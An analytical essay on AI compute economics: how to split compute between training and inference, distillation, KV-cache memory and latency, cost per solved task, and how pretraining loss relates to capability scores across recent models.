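The T² laws take the training and inference budgets as given. In 2024, Epoch AI examined how to divide compute between them, starting from the surprising observation that the two were similar in size. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large model was then typically trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens with it.

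Epoch AI explains that a developer that can trade smoothly between training and inference compute will keep trading until the two are about equal. If 1% more training compute allows 1% less inference compute at the same quality, the trade reduces total compute whenever inference uses more compute than training. Once the two are equal, a trade in either direction saves nothing.

When the exchange rate is not one to one, the best split follows it. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β allows inference compute to fall by a factor of 10^α. Then

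best share for training = α/(α + β)

If ten times the training replaces 100 times the inference, β is 1 and α is 2, and the formula gives two-thirds of the budget to training. A developer starting from an even split of 150 units each could raise training by 26% and cut inference by 37%, which would lower the total from 300 to about 283. From the formula's split of 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same trade would raise the total to about 315.

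Applied to exchange rates from earlier sections, the rule gives these shares:

| Trade | Training compute | Inference compute it replaces | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex (Jones) | 10 times | 15 times | 54% |
| Many attempts with a reliable, cheap verifier | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on more text | 16 times | 5 times | 37% |
| RL on mathematics (Ord) | 10 times | About 3 times | 33% |

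All of these lie between a third and two-thirds, although the rates differ widely. One bill would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it.

The rule needs only the exchange rate between training and inference compute near the developer's current model size, but that rate changes as the model shrinks. In the worked example, the 35-billion-parameter model at ten attempts uses 7.7 units for training and 7.0 for inference, close to an even split. At 20 billion parameters, cutting the size by another 1% would raise training compute by about 2.9%. Even the best choice for 100 attempts therefore uses much more compute for inference than for training. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way for its conclusion to fail, with demand still growing after the known ways to save inference compute have run out.

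Company spending fits the argument only loosely. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Two smaller Chinese developers were much further from parity. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half. The research figures include experiments as well as final training runs, which Epoch AI estimates separately, so they overstate what the companies spent on training the models they served. Young companies may also be training models for customers they don't have yet.

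### Distillation

Distillation can improve a small model, as can training it on more text (overtraining). When distillation is used during pretraining, a large "teacher" model processes the same text as the small one, and the small model is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", ordinary training uses only the fact that the next word was "mat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "sofa" was likely and "theorem" was not.

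Distillation uses a large model during training so that users need to run only a small one. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher already exists, distilling a 7-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens takes 0.84 × 10²³ FLOP to train the student and 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP to compute the teacher's predictions. Each token the student generates then takes 90% less compute than the teacher would use. If the student is good enough to replace the teacher, the savings exceed the compute used for distillation after about 2.9 trillion generated tokens.

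*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple and Oxford, tested when distillation beats ordinary training, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's training stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. A developer who needs to train a teacher for just one student would do better to spend all the compute on training the student directly.

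A stronger teacher improves the student only up to a point. Beyond that, the student can no longer imitate the teacher well, and the student's loss rises. Large teachers also take a lot of compute to run over trillions of tokens. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all of the teacher's compute toward a single student, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

With enough text, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, and smaller student models needed less text for this to happen. The tiny, extremely overtrained models that the T² laws favour therefore have the least to gain from this kind of distillation. It suits a developer that already has a large model and wants a good small one without paying to train it on tens of trillions of tokens.

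With a reasoning model as the teacher, distillation can take much less compute, because the student trains only on the teacher's written solutions. If the 800,000 worked answers that DeepSeek took from R1 averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is about a four-hundredth of the compute in the pretraining example, though the student must already be a competent base model.

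This kind of distillation is one reason the cost of a given level of performance falls so fast. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the effect, because heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on them and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also expects that distillation cannot turn a model below some minimum size into a capable general agent. A developer planning to replace a large model with a distilled one should therefore compare the two on its users' actual tasks.

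## Comparisons by memory, time and money

FLOP counts omit memory traffic, waiting time and price, each of which changes the comparison between a larger model and longer reasoning. While a model generates text, its chips often spend more time fetching numbers from memory than doing arithmetic with them. Users also care how long they wait, and customers pay by the token.

### What a chip reads for each token

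To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (weights) from memory. If it is serving many users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token, so this reading adds little to the cost of each answer.

The chip also has to read a record of the earlier tokens, because attention relates each new token to all of them. For every token, each layer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. This record is the KV cache. It grows with every token, and each chain of thought has its own, so users can't share it as they share the weights. Its size per token is

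2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The key-value cache of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, takes 112 KB per token. The model has 28 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (heads are attention calculations that run side by side). For each token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters, but its cache takes only 256 KB per token.

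Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combined arithmetic and memory reads in one unit by asking how many operations a chip could do in the time it takes to read a byte. For NVIDIA's B200, the figure in *Kinetics* is 562.5. Suppose each model writes a chain of 32,768 tokens, so that the cache holds 16,384 tokens on average:

| Average per generated token | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Ratio |
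|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the parameters | 1.2 billion FLOP | 64 billion FLOP | 53 |
| Cache read from memory | 1.9 GB | 4.3 GB | 2.3 |
| The same read, converted to FLOP | 1,060 billion | 2,420 billion | 2.3 |
| Total | 1,060 billion | 2,480 billion | 2.3 |

For the small model, reading the cache takes nearly 900 times as long as the arithmetic with its parameters. By the 2N rule, the large model needs 53 times as much compute per token, but the ratio falls to 2.3 when memory reads are included. Even if the small model has a single user and must read all its weights for every token, the cache is still the larger read, averaging 1.9 GB compared with 1.2 GB for the weights.

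### The best model size when memory counts

In a study presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the AIME to find the best combination of model and reasoning length at each of a range of budgets. When they counted only FLOP, every model size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When they also counted memory reads, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at budgets too small to reach 40% accuracy. The 0.6B model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible.

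Extra compute was better used on a larger model below about 14 billion parameters, and on longer reasoning or more attempts from that size up. Choosing models this way achieved the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources.

The threshold exists because long chains stop being efficient once memory is included. By the 2N rule, generating 8,000 tokens with the 14B model takes as much compute as generating 28,000 with the 4B model, which is enough to finish most problems. When memory is counted too, the 14B model's 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only about 9,000 from the 4B model.

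The threshold varies by model family. It was 14 billion parameters in this one, where the 32B model scored only 3% higher than the 14B model on the AIME, so a larger model offered little gain. The threshold would probably be higher in a family that kept improving with size. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 7 billion.

The cost model also assumes that thousands of requests share each read of the weights, as they can in a large data centre. On a laptop with one user, reading the weights can take the most time, and the researchers accept that smaller models may suit such machines better. Mixture-of-experts models strengthen the case for counting memory, because they reduce the arithmetic done with the parameters but not the work done in attention.

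### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention reduces the computation and memory reads needed for long chains by using only the most relevant part of the cache for each new token. If each token attends to at most B earlier tokens, both grow in proportion to the chain's length rather than its square.

Sadhukhan and colleagues first tested an ideal version of sparse attention that always finds the most relevant tokens. It raised the share of problems solved by up to 60 percentage points at small budgets and by more than 5 points at large ones. Ordinary attention needed over ten times the resources to match it. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters became good choices over a much wider range of budgets, because sparse attention removes most of the overhead that had put them at a disadvantage.

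Finding the exact best tokens is impractical because the system would have to score the whole cache. A practical version groups the cache into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the new token. It matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with 8.58 times fewer resources. Keeping only the most recent tokens worked badly, presumably because a proof may depend on a step from thousands of tokens earlier.

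These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the best settings for each problem after seeing the results. When they tested repeated attempts, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They also estimated speed from measurements of single layers, without building a complete serving system.

### Dividing a fixed amount of memory

Memory can also run out, because a chip has to hold both the weights and the cache. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to divide the space between them. A developer can shrink the weights by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they take up by as much as three-quarters but makes the parameters less precise.

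The team tested over 1,700 combinations of model size, precision, reasoning length, number of attempts and cache compression. The best use of memory changed at about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below that, a larger or more precise model was the better use of extra memory. Above it, more tokens were better until accuracy levelled off. These comparisons hold total memory and precision roughly equal within each row:

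| Total memory | Test | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GB | MATH-500 | 83.0% (1.7B, 10,000 tokens) | 70.0% (0.6B, 22,000 tokens) |
| 9.6 GB | AIME 2025 | 37.1% (7B, 6,000 tokens) | 27.6% (1.5B, 16 attempts of 18,000 tokens) |
| 30 GB | AIME 2025 | 39.2% (14B, 14,000 tokens) | 54.5% (7B, 16 attempts of 18,000 tokens) |

In the last row, both models are above the threshold, and the smaller one does better because it leaves room for more reasoning. Part of its lead may come from how the team limited reasoning length. The software forced each model to answer when its tokens ran out, so a model that normally reasons for more than 14,000 tokens performed worse than it otherwise would have.

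Repeated attempts need a lot of memory. Sixteen chains of 30,000 tokens from Qwen3-0.6B take up 51 GB, while its weights take up only 1.4 GB. For Qwen3-32B, the same chains take up 117 GB, about twice the size of its weights. Repeated attempts were a good use of memory only above the threshold. A separate 7-billion-parameter verifier was a poor use of memory throughout, since it took up 13 GB and barely improved on a majority vote.

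The best precision depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific knowledge, 4-bit weights were usually best, because they leave room for more parameters, which can store more facts. Mathematics and programming needed 8 or 16 bits. On the AIME, a 14B model at 8 bits beat a 32B model at 4 bits while using less memory.

The two thresholds, 4 billion parameters at 8 bits and 14 billion, differ partly because the studies made different assumptions about requests sharing a model's weights. Kim and colleagues' main results count the memory for all the weights against one request, which puts large models at a disadvantage. When they spread the weights over 16 simultaneous requests, the 0.6B model was never the best choice. The threshold was also lower on MATH-500, where even fairly small models were close to their best scores. Both studies support choosing a reasonably capable model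 before adding long reasoning, but developers would have to find the exact size for their own models and tasks.

### How long an answer takes

A model writes a chain of thought one token at a time, so adding chips doesn't let it start the 500th token before finishing the 499th. Chips can split the arithmetic for each token, but they then have to spend time exchanging results. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, found that four GPUs ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model only 1.7 times as fast as one GPU did, and that four GPUs ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model more slowly than one.

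Separate attempts don't have this limit. They can run on different chips, or together on one chip that would otherwise be partly idle. When a chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights. Sixteen attempts at the same question can share each reading, so they take only slightly longer than one.

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a single long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter ones, using s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on MATH-500. To reach 83.3% accuracy, the single chain needed about 2,500 tokens and the vote about 22,000, yet the single chain took 1.6 times as long. Going from 1 attempt to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10 points and added almost no time. With 64 attempts, accuracy rose only slightly more, and the larger cache began to slow the chip down.

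A long chain can also run faster with speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it would have generated. This made QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, up to 1.64 times as fast without changing the quality of its answers. Wang and colleagues combined this method with parallel attempts and reached 82.3% on MATH-500 within a minute.

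The advantage of parallel attempts depends on spare capacity. On a busy server, other users' requests would fill the idle time, and generating nine times as many tokens would slow those requests or require more chips. Customers who can wait can pay less. OpenAI charges half its normal rate for GPT-6 Astra in its slower Batch and Flex modes, according to CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending.

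A larger model can also be faster. Kim and colleagues found that chain-of-thought length affected total time much more than model size did. A 4B model writing 10,000 tokens was faster and more accurate than a 1.7B model writing 18,000, and used about the same amount of memory.

### Where extra compute stops helping

A buyer has to decide when to stop paying for more reasoning. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, compares 19 models and shows where more inference compute, measured in FLOP and including attention, starts to add little accuracy. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for MATH-500, that point came below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, or about 70,000 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model by the 2N rule. For AIME and GPQA Diamond, it came at a higher level of compute.

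Those curves mix models of different sizes, ages and training, so they don't show what one model gains from more reasoning. The study's results for gpt-oss-20b, which has three effort settings, are more useful for that:

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
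| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

High effort was a waste on the two easier mathematics sets and nearly doubled the score on the AIME.

The researchers also report that small models with long reasoning often matched models of more than 30 billion parameters at lower compute. A FLOP count includes the arithmetic of attention but not the reading of the cache, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Sadhukhan and colleagues. The models also differed in training. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 76.7% on the AIME, while Gemma 3 27B, which was not trained for reasoning, scored 26.7%, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of size.

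### What customers pay

OpenAI sells models of several sizes in the same generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its large model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) gives the prices of the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026. OpenAI normally charges the same price per token at every effort level, so more effort raises the bill by using more tokens:

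| Model | Price per million output tokens | Short answer, 2,000 tokens | Long reasoning, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.001 | $0.025 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $0.02 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $0.10 | $2.50 |

A short answer from Astra, the large model, costs as much as 10,000 tokens of reasoning from Sol or 200,000 from Luna, which are smaller models. These prices include profit and may include discounts, so the hundredfold price gap between Luna and Astra does not measure their difference in compute.

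The price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished task. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 have the same list prices. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran both at maximum effort and gave them the same score on its index of benchmarks, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task, which accounts for only $1.35 of the $3.26. Most of the rest was presumably for input, since an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier work.

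### The cost of a solved task

Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives the cost per solved task, which includes the money spent on failures. ARC Prize publishes both figures for its ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two, a system sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. The table covers ARC-AGI-2, with the best entry in a 2025 competition from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and the newer scores from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*:

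| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 6.5% | $0.83 | $12.83 |
| Claude Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | 8.6% | $1.93 | $22.44 |
| Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 | $2.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 | $3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 | $3.80 |

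Opus 4.8 cost about twice as much per task as o3 but solved nearly ten times as many tasks. The competition entry had the lowest cost per solved task, but it solved only a quarter of the puzzles. It also ran on a different set of puzzles, so the comparison is rough.

Average costs understate how expensive the last few successes are. When Opus 4.8 went from low to medium effort, each additional puzzle it solved cost about $7.50. From medium to high effort, each additional puzzle cost about $85, and the gain was small enough to be chance. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, going from high to maximum effort more than doubled the cost per task, from $1.04 to $2.33, and raised the score by half a point.

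ARC Prize began to require cost figures after OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with one compute budget and 87.5% with a much larger one in December 2024 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at low effort for $0.67 per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recommends that all evaluators publish what their tests cost.

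More reasoning can also make a task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that a model has to work out by playing, without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of the whole test at six effort levels. Using ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning off and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. A likely reason is that every move costs money, and a model that works out the rules sooner makes fewer useless moves.

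The software around the model made an even larger difference. When it kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort for $17,332. Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize had paid human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

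AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks, and one explanation is that developers spend increasing amounts on each attempt. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) proposes dividing the model's cost for a task of that length by the time horizon, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a person's wages.

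Ord read the rates from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. At first, extra spending lengthens the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly rate falls. It is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, after which the curve flattens and the rate rises:

| Worker | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |
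| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 near its limit |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that affordable agents would fall increasingly far behind METR's headline trend. He warned that the sample was small and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

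A more basic problem is that Ord's method makes the hourly rate too high. The spending on METR's chart is the limit for every task, and most tasks cost much less. Raising the limit can lengthen the measured horizon by letting a model finish a few four-hour tasks. Ord's method then divides the price of those tasks by a horizon of perhaps two hours.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord, and a later analysis on the same blog tested its view using the costs of individual runs. Successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. The median cost of a successful GPT-5 run on a one-to-two-hour task was $1.29. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of the horizon.

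Counting only successes favours the models, since they may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failures raised the calculated cost of some reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend. This is better evidence than Ord's reading of the chart because it uses the cost of each run. It suggests that spending grew mostly because the tasks got longer, and that the price of an hour's work changed little.

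Ord's concern still applies to a model pushed to its limit, where each further gain is expensive. But Epoch AI objects that he looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so his figures don't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price falls five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, an agent that costs $350 an hour at release would cost $35 to $70 an hour one year later.

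## What the leading models show

The leading laboratories usually change the base model, the RL and the length of reasoning together, so a new model's score can't show which change helped. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures comparing the pretraining loss of successive models with their scores on an index of general ability. Several models with very different scores had almost the same loss, so the figures come close to a natural experiment in which the base model stays nearly fixed.

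### Equal loss, unequal ability

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test, as the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the basic formula for a similar index of mathematics:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

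Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model two units above the difficulty is right 88% of the time. Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, scores 150.

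机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the values behind the charts. Epoch AI publishes its own scores for the same models, which differ from Anthropic's by about two points at most:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
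| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two models (145 to 149 for o3, 135 to 139 for GPT-4.5) don't overlap.

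Later OpenAI models show the same pattern. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, as do GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 21 points above GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.2 scores 27 points above GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

Two base models with equal loss can still differ. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so two models with the same loss could differ in medical knowledge. A newer, smaller model can also reach the same loss as an older, larger one. The comparison rules out a large improvement in predicting code as the cause of o3's lead, but several other causes remain possible.

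### Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning

o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o in two ways at once. OpenAI gave them far more RL, and they write long chains of thought before they answer. The 22 points are the combined effect. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to run o3 with answers as short as GPT-4o's, which is how Ord found that longer reasoning accounted for most of the gain in the first reasoning models.

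Comparing Claude models partly separates the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning. Neither Claude 3.5 nor 3.6 had a long reasoning mode, so better training after pretraining probably explains the 3 or 4 points between them. Claude 3.7 introduced long reasoning and gained about 7.5 more points. That gain again reflects both causes, because Anthropic had also trained 3.7 to use the extra tokens.

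Some open models come in versions that share a base. DeepSeek built three models on the base of DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | Long reasoning | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | No | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |

The March version gained 4 of R1's 6.6 extra points without a separate reasoning stage. But DeepSeek improved it with methods from R1's training, and it tends to write longer answers than the first version did. The margins of error are also several points wide. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the one that answers directly, so long reasoning and the training that makes it useful together added nearly 6 points.

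More RL can still help a model that has already had a lot of it. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the software company describes training a coding model from Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had already put K3 through extensive RL for coding. Cognition trained every level of reasoning effort in a single run and reports better performance across K3's whole range of costs, so the improvement doesn't come only from spending more per task. The published scores also show where extra RL fell short:

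| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 (K3 with more RL) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

The extra RL closed most of the gap to Astra on the first two benchmarks, and on the third SWE-2 overtook Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, the extra RL closed only about a sixth of the gap. Astra's lead there may come from a better base model or from different RL, but OpenAI has not published enough to tell. The FrontierCode result deserves less weight because the benchmark is Cognition's own.

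In June 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for plotting scores against test-time compute. Such plots would help separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning. If o3's curve lay above GPT-4o's even at 1,000 tokens, RL would have improved the reasoning itself. If the two curves met at 1,000 tokens and only o3's kept rising, the gain would come from being able to use more tokens. A single score can't distinguish these cases, and it depends on how much compute the evaluator allowed. Kaplan's index has this problem too, because Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

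Comparisons at equal token budgets suggest that both effects are real. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models usually scored higher with the same budget. GPT-5.2 needed only about a ninth of o4-mini's tokens to reach the same FrontierMath score, so it was not simply reasoning for longer. But GPT-5.2 is probably larger, which may explain part of the difference.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the best-known attempt to improve a model mainly through pretraining. OpenAI released it in February 2025 without a long reasoning mode and never published its training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote on release day that each 0.5 increase in the GPT version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

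OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April it released GPT-4.1, which it said was as good or better on many key abilities at a much lower cost, and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 on Epoch AI's index, which is consistent with that claim. The same month OpenAI released o3, which scored about ten points higher than GPT-4.5. At $40 per million output tokens, a customer could buy nearly four times as many output tokens from o3 for the same money.

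Without long reasoning, GPT-4.5 scored 9 or 10 points higher than GPT-4o, close to half of o3's gain. GPT-4.5's improvement looks small for the compute it used mainly because RL and longer reasoning took so little compute at that time.

GPT-4.5 may also have been a weak test of pretraining. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E, the loss that no model can remove. An unreleased OpenAI model has since reached 0.732, so E must be lower than that. A tenfold increase in compute should therefore have reduced the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.85 or less, but GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. This calculation relies on Karpathy's informal figure and applies a formula fitted to general text to a test on code. If it is roughly right, the improvement was little more than half of what the extra compute should have produced, which would fit gw's view that OpenAI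 was having trouble with pretraining in those years.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of GPT-4.5's lower loss came from its size and how much from its data. Open models show that either can matter a lot. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, and they scored 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion. The first increase in size, nearly ninefold, added 10 points, and the second, nearly sixfold, added 3.5. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters but was trained largely on text written by other models, scored 131. Phi-4 may still be less useful than the largest Llama, which is 29 times its size, because carefully chosen training text can raise benchmark scores more than it raises general ability.

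### The case for pretraining

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, interprets the same history differently. He thinks the many methods developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already created. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. The better a model predicts text, the less space it needs to store it, because a token it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. A loss of 0.99, GPT-3.5's figure, means 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 means 1.10. At those rates, a million tokens of code would take up about 179 and 137 kilobytes, respectively, with a suitable encoding program.

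The argument that this leads to intelligence is that the remaining savings are hard to find. A weak model can exploit spelling and grammar, but to predict the next line of an unfamiliar program, a model has to work out what the program does. Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models, reports that the GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining in the same way and preferred loss to benchmarks as a measure of progress. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

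Pachocki also links abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he says groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The first link is weak evidence because OpenAI noticed it afterwards and had also been improving its RL and test-time methods. The second is a prediction made in advance. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about three months at its 2026 rate of improvement, or in about seven months at its average rate since GPT-3.5.

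Kaplan's equal-loss comparisons don't refute Pachocki. A base model could contain abilities that GPT-4o's training failed to draw out and o3's training did. On that reading, the 22 points measure how much of the base model's ability OpenAI had left unused, and that unused ability would eventually run out without better pretraining. This reading is weak because it fits almost any result. It would be easier to test if Pachocki gave a maximum score for a base model with a given loss, which later training could then exceed or fail to reach.

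In 2026 both measures improved together. 机器之心's figures for Anthropic include three models that the company has not released:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
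| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across the whole list, lower loss goes with higher ability, as Pachocki would expect, but the relation is loose from one model to the next. From Fable 5 to 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From 5.1 to 5.2, the loss fell more than five times as much, but the score rose by almost the same amount as before. The August model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

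OpenAI's models show a similar mismatch over a longer period. According to 机器之心, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found no speed-up in the capability index to match the much faster fall in the models' loss since early 2026. If each 0.01 drop in loss always added the same number of points, the index should have accelerated just as sharply. Part of the benefit may come later, since a developer needs time to train a new base model with RL.

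### Two ways of using compute on mathematics

OpenAI used test-time compute in different ways to produce its mathematical results of autumn 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

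Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent would in a century, but they use little compute compared with a training run. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, together they would have written about 160 billion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to write 45 trillion to use as much compute as its pretraining did, so the agents' writing would take about 0.35% of that compute. Reading files and long contexts could multiply that several times, but the total would still be a small fraction of the compute used to train the model.

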